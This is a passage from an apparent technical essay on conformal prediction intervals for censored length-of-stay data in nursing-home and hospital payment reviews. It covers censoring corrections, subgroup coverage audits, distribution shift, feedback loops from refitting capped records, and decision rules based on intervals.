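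They then used records of 14,861 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, who had tested positive for COVID-19 by January 2021. Only 484 had died of it, so about 97 percent of the survival times were censored. With a 99 percent target and a 14-day cutoff, the estimated coverage was close to 99 percent. For many lower-risk patients the bound was 14 days, the longest the method could report. Heavy censoring caused few problems here because the question was whether patients would survive two weeks.

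A single cutoff works badly if some patients' records end much sooner than others'. A low cutoff wastes information about patients with long records, while a high one keeps few of the patients whose records tend to end early and gives them huge weights. In *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs*, Gui, Hore and colleagues (2022) use each patient's predicted quantile as the cutoff and try a series of quantile levels. At each level, they keep the patients whose observation would have reached their predicted quantile and estimate the weighted share whose event came before it. They choose the highest level for which this share is at most 10 percent at that level and every lower one.

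Gui and colleagues also limit the predicted figures so that no weight exceeds the logarithm of the number of calibration patients, about 6.9 for 1,000 patients. Without this limit, results varied widely in two simulated designs. In the four designs with a single patient characteristic, the limited version came close to 90 percent coverage, while censored random forests fell short in all four and the Cox model in three. Its bounds were also higher, and so more informative, than those from a fixed cutoff. The method is doubly robust.

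### Records without a known censoring date

Like Powell's method, both of these require the date when observation would have ended for every patient, which payment reviews don't supply.

Calibrating on completed stays alone goes wrong because they are shorter on average than all stays, as the ten-stay example showed. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues explain this problem in *Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data* (2025).

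Davidov and colleagues weight each completed stay by one divided by the estimated chance that such a patient's record would be complete. They prove that, apart from estimation error, the weighted data can only overstate the share of patients below any given duration. This error moves both kinds of bound down, which is safe for a lower bound but dangerous for an upper bound. If the data overstate how many patients finish within 40 days, an analyst will accept 40 days as a 90 percent upper bound when fewer than 90 percent of patients recover by then.

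Sesia and Svetnik (2024), in *Doubly Robust Conformalized Survival Analysis with Right-Censored Data*, fill in the missing dates instead. For a patient who recovered on day 9, they draw a hypothetical censoring date after day 9 from a fitted model, then apply either of the earlier methods. They also cap the result at the survival model's own 0.1 quantile, which makes it doubly robust. This method too produces only lower bounds. Its guarantee holds in the limit of large samples, and they describe their finite-sample guarantees as too loose to be useful in practice. Ren, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Survival Counterfactuals Prediction for General Right-Censored Data*, also work on lower bounds, for a patient's survival under alternative treatments.

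### Bounding the right tail

The cutoff method for lower bounds doesn't directly give useful upper bounds. The shorter of the needed stay and 14 days is never more than 14, so an upper bound of 14 on it is always correct but doesn't show who needs longer. A late enough cutoff does help. If the analyst can show that the shorter of the needed stay and 100 days is at most 60 for nine patients in ten, then the needed stay is at most 60 days for the same patients. Medicare's 100-day maximum is a natural cutoff.

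*Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (Mao, 2026) uses a fixed horizon of this kind to obtain both lower and upper bounds. It assumes that every kind of patient has some minimum chance of being observed to the horizon and that recorded characteristics explain the censoring. The method weights completed cases by their chance of remaining uncensored, then chooses the smallest correction at which the estimated coverage reaches the target.

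As a simplified example of how the weights matter, suppose the model gave all ten patients the same prediction and the target is 80 percent, which corresponds to the ninth of ten scores. If every recorded stay is treated as complete, the ninth-shortest is 34 days. With the Kaplan-Meier weights from the previous section, the completed stays up to day 34 count as only 8.1 patients, so the bound rises to 50 days. If the patient with the 50-day stay had also lost payment, the completed stays would never add up to nine patients, so the threshold would be infinite and the method would return the whole range up to the horizon.

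Mao gets more information from incomplete records in two ways. First, a record can show whether a prediction was right before the patient's outcome is known. For example, someone whose payment ended on day 40 has already exceeded a 36-day bound. Second, when the record doesn't show this, another model estimates the chance that the outcome will fall inside the interval, given the patient's history so far.

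Mao tested these steps by simulating a year of repeated hospital stays, with 400 calibration patients and a 90 percent target for covering both days alive and days alive out of hospital. The table shows the results when censoring ended 60 percent of records early. Widths are for days alive out of hospital, and the last column gives the 90th percentile of average width across runs.

| Calibration | Coverage rate | Average width | Widest tenth of runs |
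|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 89.9% | 50 days | 60 days |
| Weights, using fully observed outcomes | 89.9% | 128 days | 365 days |
| Weights, using settled cases as well | 88.8% | 75 days | 154 days |
| Weights and a model for unsettled cases | 89.8% | 52 days | 62 days |

The second row has almost perfect coverage, but in at least one run in ten its interval spanned the entire year. A buyer who checked only the coverage rate would miss this.

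The full method is doubly robust, so it should tolerate an error in one of its two models but not in both. Mao tested this in a separate simulation where a risk factor affected both patients' health and how early their records ended. Leaving the factor out of the censoring model reduced the weighted method's coverage to 78.4 percent. Adding the second model, with the factor included, restored coverage to 91.1 percent. When both models left it out, coverage fell to 72.7 percent. Omitting walking distance could have the same effect in nursing-home claims.

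The formal guarantee is much weaker than the simulation results. If a quarter of patients remain observable to the horizon and both models are perfect, Mao's formula gives about 106,000 calibration patients as the number needed to keep coverage within 5 points of the target for nine calibration groups in ten. The simulations came close to the target with 400 calibration patients, so the formula is very pessimistic, but an auditor can't cite the formula to prove that a bound from a few hundred censored stays is reliable.

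### Updating the bound during a stay

An upper bound set at admission, like any prediction made then, is out of date for patients still in care. In the running example, 20 percent of those who remain after day 20 need more than 49 days, and the 90 percent bound for that group is 63 days.

Wang, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes*, use everything recorded up to a chosen date to calibrate two-sided intervals specifically for people who have not had the event by then. In simulations, this shortened the median interval by up to 75 percent compared with methods that use only initial information, and coverage stayed close to the target. On two public data sets, the reduction was between 9 and 60 percent for predictions made at year five.

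The censoring assumption is also easier to satisfy. It allows the chance that payment stops on a given day to depend on anything in the patient's record up to that day, including therapy notes. If a reviewer ends payment because the notes describe a patient walking 50 feet, and the analyst has those notes, the cut-off doesn't bias the estimate. A decision based on an unrecorded phone call could still bias it.

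To bound the right tail, Wang and colleagues assume that every patient has some minimum chance of being observed until the event, however late it comes. The guarantee weakens quickly as that chance falls. If half the patients are still in care and the minimum chance is one in ten, the allowance for errors in the censoring model is 200 times the typical error. A typical error of one percentage point would then make the guarantee meaningless, although actual coverage might still be good.

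### Relying on a model, or bounding only some patients

Other methods work without long records by making more assumptions or by giving fewer people an upper bound. In *Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis*, Qin, Piao and colleagues (2024) repeatedly resample the data under a chosen regression model to produce one-sided and two-sided intervals. According to *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (2025), their approach requires the regression model to be correct and takes a lot of computation. If the records stop on day 20, nobody can check whether the model is correct for longer stays.

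Holmes and Marandon assume only that past and new patients are exchangeable, and nothing about why records end early. This is enough for a guarantee in samples of any size. Their method first predicts whether a new patient's record would be complete. If it predicts this with enough confidence, it gives a two-sided interval calibrated on completed cases; otherwise, it gives only a lower bound.

In a nursing home, the patients most similar to completed cases are probably those who recover before a reviewer intervenes. They would get upper bounds, while patients who recover slowly, who are most exposed to a limit, would not. The guarantee also averages over patients with and without upper bounds. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have complete records, the target is 90 percent, and the method gives 100 patients an upper bound. Up to 50 of those 100 intervals could be wrong without violating the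 guarantee. Holmes and Marandon recommend one-sided bounds when censoring is heavy.

### Choosing among them when most long stays are cut short

The table compares the options for a plan whose records rarely follow a long stay to its end.

| Option | What has to be true | What a slow-recovering patient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Treat recorded stays as complete | Patients did not stay beyond their need | A valid lower bound and an upper bound that is too short |
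| Weight the completed stays | The records explain the cut-offs, and some patients of every kind remain observable to the horizon | An upper bound, possibly very wide |
| Rely on a fitted model | The model's shape is correct beyond the last cut-off | An upper bound that the plan's own data can't check |
| Bound only patients who resemble completed cases | Past and new patients are exchangeable | Usually a lower bound only |
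| Calibrate on patients randomly exempted from the limit | The plan pays until an independent clinician finds that the need has ended | An upper bound with the simple proof |

The last option is best for a plan that can afford it. The plan can train its model on ordinary records, even distorted ones, because the proof doesn't depend on the model. It then calibrates on exempt patients, whose needed stays are known. If one admission in ten is exempt, the plan will have 99 of these patients after 990 admissions. The clinician's judgment defines the needed stay, so a clinician who keeps patients too long would make the bound too long.

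If no patients were exempt, weighting is reasonable when reviewers' notes are in the data and many long stays continued past the usual cut-off. The analyst should report how many completed long stays support the bound and how much weight they carry, because three patients can determine the bound, as in the ten-stay example. Calculating the bound with and without a factor such as walking distance would show how sensitive it is to what the reviewers knew.

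If neither condition holds, the method should report no finite upper bound. A plan that stopped paying on day 20 for everyone in the running example could report that a patient has a 90 percent chance of needing at least eight days, and that its records can't establish an upper bound at that level. Software may print the longest recorded stay, here 20 days, instead of infinity. An auditor who sees an upper bound equal to the plan's cut-off should ask whether any patient's care continued past it.

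## Checking the intervals by patient group and after deployment

A conformal guarantee of 90 percent coverage is an average over all patients. Suppose 80 percent of a plan's nursing-home patients are routine cases and 20 percent are complex ones, with several illnesses and nobody at home to help. If the upper bounds cover 95 percent of routine patients and 70 percent of complex ones, overall coverage is still 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent. Among 1,000 patients, 40 of the 800 routine ones and 60 of the 200 complex ones would need to stay longer than their upper bounds, which makes a complex patient six times as likely as a routine one to do so.

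A single bound for everyone can cover one patient group less often than another. Suppose four in five patients are routine, with a median needed stay of 15.5 days, and the rest are complex, with a median of 34 days. Both groups have the log standard deviation of 0.7 from the running example. A bound of 49 days then covers 95 percent of routine patients and 70 percent of complex ones. Separate bounds of 38 and 83 days would cover 90 percent of each group, and the average bound across all patients would be slightly lower, at 47 days.

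Real hospital records show the same pattern. The intervals of Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues covered 95 percent of patients overall but only 82 percent of the hardest-to-predict fifth, so they must have covered about 98 percent of the rest.

### Long predicted stays in Swiss intensive care

Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, compared four conformal methods on stays in 18 Swiss intensive care units, each with more than 10,000 admissions. For each unit, they fitted a linear regression to the logarithm of length of stay, using inputs such as age, sex, severity of illness and nursing workload. They then tested each method's intervals on the most recent quarter of admissions, 77,312 stays in all.

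| Method | How it sets the width | Overall coverage | Coverage for long predicted stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares prediction machine | Nearly the same for every patient | Correct | Too low |
| Conformal binning | From past patients with similar predictions | Correct | About right |
| Conformal isotonic distributional regression | From past patients, with longer predictions tied to longer stays | Correct | About right |
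| Conformalized quantile regression | From a fitted lower and upper quantile | Correct | About right |

The least squares machine's overall coverage rate was right because its intervals covered too many of the patients with short predicted stays. An auditor who looked only at overall coverage could not have distinguished the four methods.

The problem arises because errors are larger for longer predicted stays. If equal numbers of patients have predicted medians of 10, 20 and 40 days, with the running example's spread, adding 33 days to every prediction gives upper bounds that cover 90 percent of patients overall. Those bounds cover 98 percent of patients with 10-day predictions, 92 percent of those with 20-day predictions and 80 percent of those with 40-day predictions.

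The Swiss results carry over only partly to nursing homes. An intensive care stay normally ends when clinicians move the patient, so the records reflect what patients needed more closely than an insurer's claims do. The coverage figures are averages across the 18 units, so coverage in a single unit could have been lower. The test also sorted patients only by predicted stay, so patients who live alone, for example, could still be under-covered at every predicted length.

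### What no method can guarantee

Ideally, a bound would have a 90 percent chance of being long enough for each individual patient, given everything in that patient's record. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why conformal prediction can't guarantee this. They give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients overall but never for patients under 25. Earlier work had proved that any method that guarantees coverage for every individual, whatever the distribution, must produce intervals that are infinitely long on average for almost every patient. When inputs such as blood pressure vary continuously, no past patient matches a new one exactly, so without further assumptions nobody can rule out that the new patient is quite unlike their nearest neighbors in the data.

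Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker goal, 90 percent coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients. They proved that no method can do this with intervals much shorter than those from the crude solution of aiming for 99 percent coverage overall. Even if the 1 percent of patients who are missed all fall in one tenth of the population, 90 percent of that tenth is still covered. In the running example, aiming for 99 percent raises the bound from 49 days to 102, which is past the end of Medicare's benefit.

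A coverage guarantee is possible for groups that the analyst names in advance. The simplest approach, Mondrian conformal prediction, calibrates separately within each group. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, a 2025 paper on predicting changes in brain volume, reports that intervals calibrated on all participants together fell short of the target coverage for Black and Asian participants and people with mild cognitive impairment. Calibrating by group widened their intervals and brought coverage up to the target.

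Separate calibration needs enough patients in each group. With 20 calibration patients, the true coverage of a 90 percent bound varies from one calibration sample to the next with a standard deviation of about 6 points. With five, no finite 90 percent bound exists, and software that uses the largest of the five scores gets only 83 percent coverage. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of predictions for Alzheimer's patients, found this problem in practice. Calibrating by group within single folds of the data left 71 percent of high-risk subgroups under-covered, compared with 44 percent when all patients shared one calibration. For one rare subgroup, the interval shrank to a fifth of the reference width and missed that subgroup's patients.

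Mondrian groups also can't overlap, although a patient can be over 85, live alone and have dementia. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, removed this restriction. Their method gives each patient a correction that depends on all the groups the patient belongs to. It finds the corrections with a quantile regression on the calibration scores that also includes the new patient. Coverage in every named group is then at least 90 percent and at most

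90% + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of patients)

where n is the number of calibration patients. With 10 groups and 1,000 calibration patients, coverage for a group that makes up a fifth of patients lies between 90 and 95 percent. For a group that makes up one patient in 100, the upper limit is above 100 percent, so its bounds could be far longer than necessary. In the Alzheimer's audit, this method matched the coverage of the researchers' own remedy to within about a point on average.

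Calibrating a group separately protects the group as a whole, but not everyone in it. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example from US medical spending data, where calibrating women separately gave a minority of them lower coverage than the pooled method did. An auditor therefore has to choose groups carefully, and should include any that lawyers, clinicians or patients have raised concerns about.

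### The auditor's checks, in order

**Coverage by group and by predicted length.** The auditor needs test patients whom the analyst did not use for fitting or calibration. For each group, the auditor counts the patients who needed longer than their upper bound, then repeats the count for each tenth of the predicted stays. The groups should include facility and region, because in Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues' data, regional factors accounted for 41 percent of the variance in length of stay and hospital factors for another 12.5 percent. For a two-sided interval, the auditor should count misses above and below it separately.

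Some groups will show low coverage by chance. If an auditor checks 20 groups of 50 patients and true coverage is 90 percent in all of them, about one group will show 82 percent or less. A low figure is a reason to collect more cases from that group, and it becomes convincing evidence of a real shortfall if it recurs in the next quarter's data.

Two bounds with the same coverage can leave patients short by very different amounts. If the 49-day bound for routine and complex patients were used as a limit, complex patients would have an average of 10 unmet days each and routine patients one. The standard measure for two-sided intervals is the interval score, where lower is better. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) describes it as the width of the interval plus a penalty for each day by which the outcome falls outside it. For an 80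 percent interval, the penalty is 10 per day. If a patient's interval runs from 8 to 49 days, the score is 41 if they need 30 days and 41 + 110 = 151 if they need 60. In the Swiss study, the least squares machine had the worst score, and the other three methods were nearly tied.

Allen, Burnello and Ziegel also split the average score into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

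Uncertainty is the score from giving everyone the same best interval. Discrimination is how much the score could improve because the intervals differ between patients. Miscalibration is how much the score worsens because those intervals have the wrong endpoints. A vendor whose intervals are wrong for long predicted stays has a high miscalibration term even if overall coverage is perfect. For a one-sided upper bound, the pinball loss takes the place of the interval score.

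**Interval width.** Buyers usually prefer the method with the shortest intervals among those with the right coverage. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, 60 percent of patients recover within four years and 80 percent within five. Two doctors, Alice and Bob, predict recovery times. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years." Bob tells three quarters of his patients "zero to five years" and the rest, chosen at random, that they will recover immediately. Both are right for 60 percent of patients. Bob's intervals look better because they average 3.75 years to Alice's four, although a quarter of his patients get a useless answer.

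The trick doesn't always shorten intervals. In the running example, giving one patient in 20 a bound of zero would mean raising everyone else's to 62 days, and the average would rise from 49 to 59. Min and colleagues show that the trick can work when the underlying model fits badly, which is common. They test for it by running the software repeatedly on the same patient and measuring how much the interval changes. Intervals can also vary between runs for other reasons, such as random steps in training, but even then a patient's bound shouldn't depend on which run the reviewer saw.

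A vendor can get a similar gain without randomness by lowering coverage for the patients whose long stays need wide intervals. The table compares three rules for the routine and complex patients above. All three rules have 90 percent coverage overall.

| Rule | Bound, routine | Bound, complex | Coverage, routine | Coverage, complex | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bound for everyone | 49 days | 49 days | 95% | 70% | 49 days |
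| 90 percent in each group | 38 days | 83 days | 90% | 90% | 47 days |
| Shortest average bound | 41 days | 67 days | 92% | 83% | 46 days |

The last rule's intervals are one day narrower on average, but its miss rate for complex patients is 17 percent instead of 10. Comparing methods by width is fair only after coverage is right in every group that matters.

**Censoring assumptions.** All of these counts depend on how long each patient needed to stay, which the auditor doesn't know for patients who lost payment before recovering. Suppose a group has 200 test patients, of whom 150 recovered within their bounds, 10 stayed longer and 40 lost payment before the bound. Coverage is 75 percent if all 40 needed longer than the bound, and 95 percent if none did. The auditor should report both figures, along with an estimate that weights the completed stays, and check whether the conclusion changes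 between them. The gap between the two figures will usually be widest for complex patients, who face the most reviews.

This check comes last because it repeats all the others, but it can overturn their results. If a plan stops paying for everyone on day 20 and the auditor treats recorded stays as needed stays, a 20-day bound will appear to have 100 percent coverage in every group, no misses and a very competitive width, even if some patients needed to stay longer.

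### When the patients change

A bound that passes every check in January can fail by June because the mix of patients has changed, even if nothing has changed for any individual patient. If complex patients grow from 20 to 40 percent of admissions, the single 49-day bound covers 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70, or 85 percent. Bounds that cover 90 percent of each group still cover 90 percent overall when the mix changes, which is another reason to calibrate by group. Gibbs and colleagues' method extends this to other changes in the mix that the analyst can specify in advance, such as a gradual shift toward older patients.

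The harder case is a change in how long patients with the same records need care. Hospitals might start discharging people earlier and sicker, or an insurer might use the model in a region where fewer patients have family nearby. Reweighting can't fix this, because it assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same distribution of stays. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* gives an idea of how large the shortfall can be. Four conformal procedures for classifying pancreatic tumors aimed for 95 percent coverage in a new group of patients and reached between 78 and 85 percent, even though some corrected for differences in the patient mix. An insurer that buys a model calibrated on another plan's members should recalibrate it on its own members before relying on the stated rate.

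### When the prediction changes the stays

Length-of-stay tools are meant to change how long patients stay, so a tool that works makes the old records out of date. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that estimates each patient's chance of discharge in the next 24 and 48 hours at seven Connecticut hospitals. The paper reports that the tool shortened stays by an average of 0.67 days, based on a comparison of 15 units that used it fully in early 2023 with 12 that had not yet done so.

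| Average stay, January 15 to April 15 | 2021 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units using the tool in 2023 | 4.76 days | 4.98 days | +0.22 |
| Comparison units | 4.96 days | 5.85 days | +0.89 |

Stays in the units with the tool were slightly longer than they had been two years earlier, but they rose 0.67 days less than in the comparison units. Attributing that difference to the tool assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Na and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a few very long stays could sway the averages. They also found that patients whom the model had flagged for discharge returned to hospital less often, but that analysis used data from before the tool went into production, so it can't show whether the extra discharges were safe.

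If the effect is real, a model fitted to 2023 records from units without the tool would predict stays that are too long for units that use it, and its upper bounds would cover a larger share of patients there than the stated rate. This mismatch could come from better care, such as ordering a walker a day earlier, or from staff sending people home too soon, so it isn't necessarily a fault in the model.

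*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can remain accurate after deployment even when its use harms patients. In its example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients predicted to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would help most. Suppose that, when everyone got radiotherapy, 60 percent of patients with slow tumors and 50 percent of those with fast ones survived six months. If survival with fast tumors falls to 30 percent without treatment, the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 30. The model then separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because more patients with fast tumors die when the hospital withholds treatment.

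Length-of-stay limits can make predictions come true in the same way. If a tool predicts 17 days, payment stops on day 17, and the family can't afford to continue, the recorded stay will match the prediction exactly. A model can also become less accurate because it helped clinicians prevent what it predicted, and van Amsterdam and colleagues warn against withdrawing a model for that reason.

They also prove that if a model's probabilities are well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it, then its use changed no treatment that affects the outcome. Their proofs cover a simple setting where the treatment, the outcome and the single patient characteristic are all yes-or-no, in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. The practical advice, which applies more generally, is that a hospital or plan should monitor what care patients receive and what happens to them.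 The best test is a cluster randomized trial, in which only randomly chosen clinicians see the predictions.

### The retraining loop

Analysts usually respond to outdated predictions by refitting the model to newer records. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study what happens when the model's predictions have affected those records. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

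Suppose needed stays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days, meaning that the same share of the remaining patients recovers each day. A plan uses the mean as its limit, L, and everyone who reaches the limit leaves. The recorded stay is then the shorter of the needed stay and L. Its average is the share of patients still in care, added up over every day until the limit:

average recorded stay = ∫ e^(−t/20) dt, from t = 0 to L, = 20 × (1 − e^(−L/20))

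The first limit is 20 days, so the average recorded stay is 20 × (1 − e^(−1)), or 12.6 days. The plan refits its model to these records and makes the new mean, 12.6 days, the next limit. Repeating this lowers the limit to 9.4 days, then to 7.5.

| Model | Limit | Patients who need longer | Unmet days per admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 days | 37% | 7.4 |
| After one refit | 12.6 days | 53% | 10.6 |
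| After two refits | 9.4 days | 63% | 12.5 |
| After three refits | 7.5 days | 69% | 13.8 |

After ten refits the limit is about three days, although the patients are as sick as at the start. The limit would fall even if stays didn't follow an exponential distribution, because capping stays at their mean lowers the mean whenever some stays are longer than the mean. In the running example, the limit falls from 25.6 days to 18.6, 15.4 and then 13.6. Appeals and patients who pay for themselves slow the decline if the model's records include their full stays.

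Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if refitting it to the data that result from its use returns the same model. They prove that repeated refitting converges to such a model when the data respond only mildly to changes in the predictions and the loss function is suitably curved. A stable model need not be the most accurate one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops ways to search directly for the model with the lowest error on the data that result from its use.

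That search would be a mistake for a payment limit. If a plan refuses payment on admission and everyone leaves at once, a prediction of zero days is both stable and perfectly accurate. Neither property reflects what patients needed, so a plan shouldn't treat either as evidence that its limits are sound.

### A median that stays put

By contrast, refitting does not change a limit set at the median. If half of patients need more than 20 days and the plan caps stays at 20, half of the recorded stays will be shorter than 20 days and the other half exactly 20, so their median is still 20. Refitting also leaves a limit at the 0.9 quantile unchanged.

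This stability is misleading because the model stays calibrated at its median after the plan introduces the limit, even though the limit cuts half the patients' stays short. The auditor can detect the harm only by checking a different event, such as whether patients are still in the facility on day 21. Half were before the limit, and none are afterwards. The limit also keeps the recorded median at 20 days even if patients become sicker and their true median need grows to 30.

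It can fall, though, for at least three reasons:

- **Patients leave before the limit.** If a facility discharges people two days early to avoid an unpaid bill, the recorded median is 18 days. The next limit is 18, people leave on day 16, and the limit loses two days at every refit.
- **Some stays end early for unrelated reasons.** If one patient in ten loses payment in the first week or so regardless of need, the recorded median drops to about 18 days and then stops falling, provided the share remains the same.
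- **Chance errors accumulate in one direction.** Each refit uses a limited number of patients, so its estimate is a little too high or too low. A low estimate becomes a cap that hides the longer stays needed to correct it, while a high one leaves room for the next refit to come out lower. With 100 similar patients per refit, the limit in the running example would typically be between 17 and 18 days after ten refits.

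A plan that refits to the mean can break the loop by treating stays that ended at the limit as censored. In the exponential example, dividing the total recorded days by the number of patients who recovered gives 12.6 / 0.632, or 20 days, at the first refit and every later one. This works because the example assumes a constant recovery rate. With real patients, records that stop at day 20 don't show what the rate is afterwards.

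Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, propose predicting what would happen if nobody used the tool. In the setting they analyze, such a model stays the same when analysts refit it correctly. For nursing homes, the model would predict how long a patient would need to stay if the plan set no limit, and estimating this requires some patients whose stays the plan didn't limit.

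### What each failure looks like in monitoring data

| Failure | What the data show | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds are too short for one group | Overall coverage is right, but coverage is low for that group or for long predicted stays | Calibrate by group and by predicted length |
| The mix of patients changes | Overall coverage moves while coverage within each group holds steady | Calibrate by group, or reweight to the new mix |
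| Needs change within a group | Coverage falls within the group | Recalibrate on recent patients with no limit |
| The limit makes its own predictions come true | Errors shrink, and discharges bunch on the predicted date | Compare with patients whose reviewers don't see the prediction |
| The plan refits a mean to capped records | Predictions fall at every refit while patients' condition on admission stays the same | Treat capped stays as censored, or refit on patients with no limit |
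| The plan refits a median to capped records | Predictions never rise, and about half of stays end exactly on the limit | Refit on patients with no limit |

Several of these signals have innocent explanations. Predictions also fall when therapy improves, and discharges can bunch on a date because families plan around it. The plan could usually tell whether the explanation is innocent by exempting a random group of patients from the limit. Suppose its "median" has drifted from 20 days to 15. Among 100 exempt patients like those in the running example, about 66 would need longer than 15 days. If 15 days were the true median, about 50 would, and a gap this large would arise by chance in about one audit in a thousand.

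## Using an interval in a payment review

If a patient's file gives only "20 days," a patient still in bed on day 21 looks late. In the running example, the 80 percent interval runs from day 8 to day 49, so the same patient is well within the ordinary range. Day 20 is a reasonable time to examine the patient again, and a stay that reaches day 49 is long enough that someone should ask what is delaying discharge.

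Neither date shows that the patient has recovered. Of the patients who still need care after day 20, only about one in 18 recovers over the next day. If a plan sent all of them a notice on day 20 and stopped paying two days later, 89 percent would still need care at that point.

### Updating the forecast during the stay

To update an admission forecast on day t, the analyst looks only at patients who still need care then. Their new median is the day x at which half of them will have recovered:

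P(T > x) = 0.5 × P(T > t)

For the 90 percent upper bound, 0.1 replaces 0.5.

| Day of review | Share of the group still needing care | Median further stay | 90 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 100% | 20 days | Day 49 |
| Day 10 | 84% | 13 days | Day 53 |
| Day 20 | 50% | 12 days | Day 63 |
| Day 32 | 25% | 13 days | Day 79 |
| Day 49 | 10% | 14 days | Day 102 |

From day 10 onward, the median remaining stay is still 12 to 14 days, because the people who recover quickly have already left. At day 49, the updated bound is past day 100, when Medicare's benefit runs out.

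This update uses only the fact that the patient is still there. Therapy notes should move the forecast much further, in either direction. On day 20, a patient who climbed a flight of stairs yesterday is probably close to leaving, but one who has just caught pneumonia isn't.

The updated medians can also set the review dates, which would then fall on days 20, 32 and 45 instead of every week from day 20. If reviewers again make a mistake one time in ten, a patient who needs 50 days has a 41 percent chance of losing payment too early under weekly reviews and a 27 percent chance under the wider schedule. But if a patient recovers on day 21 and the facility doesn't send them home, they could stay 11 unneeded days before the next review, compared with six under weekly reviews.

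The upper bound is useful for flagging stays to review. Suppose that one patient in 20 stays for 30 days after recovering, perhaps because the facility profits from each day. About 5 percent of the patients in the building on day 20 no longer need care, compared with about 18 percent on day 49. A reviewer will therefore find unneeded care nearly four times as often in the day-49 group, but more than four in five of those patients will still need to be there. Some of the patients who need to be there will be waiting for something the plan could supply, such as a wheelchair ramp.

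### From a range to a decision

Researchers disagree about how a decision maker should use a range. Much of their work concerns prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers, such as diagnoses, that contain the true one with a stated probability. A length-of-stay interval is a prediction set whose possible answers are durations.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that such sets suit people who care more about avoiding bad results than about the best average. Their rule takes each possible action, finds its worst result among the outcomes in the set, and chooses the action whose worst result is least bad:

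chosen action = the a that maximizes the minimum of u(a, y) over all y in the set

Here u(a, y) is the value of taking action a when the outcome is y. Suppose a patient on day 20 may need up to 43 more days, and an unmet day counts as four times as bad as an unneeded one. If the reviewer stops payment, the worst result is 43 unmet days, which is as bad as 172 unneeded days. If the reviewer approves another week and then looks again, the worst result is seven unneeded days. Under the rule, the reviewer therefore approves the week.

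A payer who minimizes the average cost would do the same here, since the average patient at day 20 needs 19 more days. The two payers choose differently when the notes suggest recovery. If there is a 5 percent chance that the patient still needs care, stopping costs about 3.7 on average and another week costs about 6.7, assuming that the next review is accurate, so the payer who minimizes the average cost stops. A cautious payer who uses a 99 percent interval continues, because the interval still includes a long stay.

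Kiyani and colleagues tested their rule on chest X-rays, where the possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and more testing. A calibrated model that chose the action with the best average value recommended no action for more than 60 percent of COVID-19 patients. Their rule cut that to under 10 percent and lowered the average value by less than 5 percent. Part of the difference comes from the values they assigned. Doing nothing for a COVID-19 patient scored 10 points below quarantine, while quarantining a healthy person scored 8 points below leaving them alone. If the penalty for a missed infection had been larger, the calibrated model would also have recommended action more often.

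In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) doubt that prediction sets help most decision makers. A set doesn't rank its members, so there is no single correct way to use it to get the best average result, whereas a calibrated probability has an obvious use. Readers also mistake an average guarantee for a statement about an individual patient. Clinicians may have information that the model lacks, in which case even a calibrated probability can mislead them.

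The ranking problem is easy to reduce for lengths of stay, because durations have an order and a report can print the 0.1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles side by side. The objection about what the clinician knows is harder to answer. On day 20 the model gives a one-in-three chance of recovery within a week, which is right on average for patients with the same records but too high for those whom a therapist has just watched fail to stand. I think Hullman and colleagues are right that the interval should not take precedence over that observation, and the reviewer who never sees the patient relies on the interval most.

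### Guarantees about the action taken

An interval can contain the right answer while the reviewer still does the wrong thing. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2022, calibrates a loss instead of a coverage rate. The loss must be bounded and must never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. For n calibration patients and a largest possible loss B, the analyst picks the lowest threshold at which

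(total calibration loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The loss is a patient's unmet days up to day 100, so B is 100. In the running example, a fixed limit would have to be about day 62 to keep unmet days to an average of one per admission. With 999 calibration patients, the formula gives a slightly later limit, about day 64. Unlike the 0.9 quantile, this method controls the number of unmet days, but only on average, and it requires patients whose needed stays are known.

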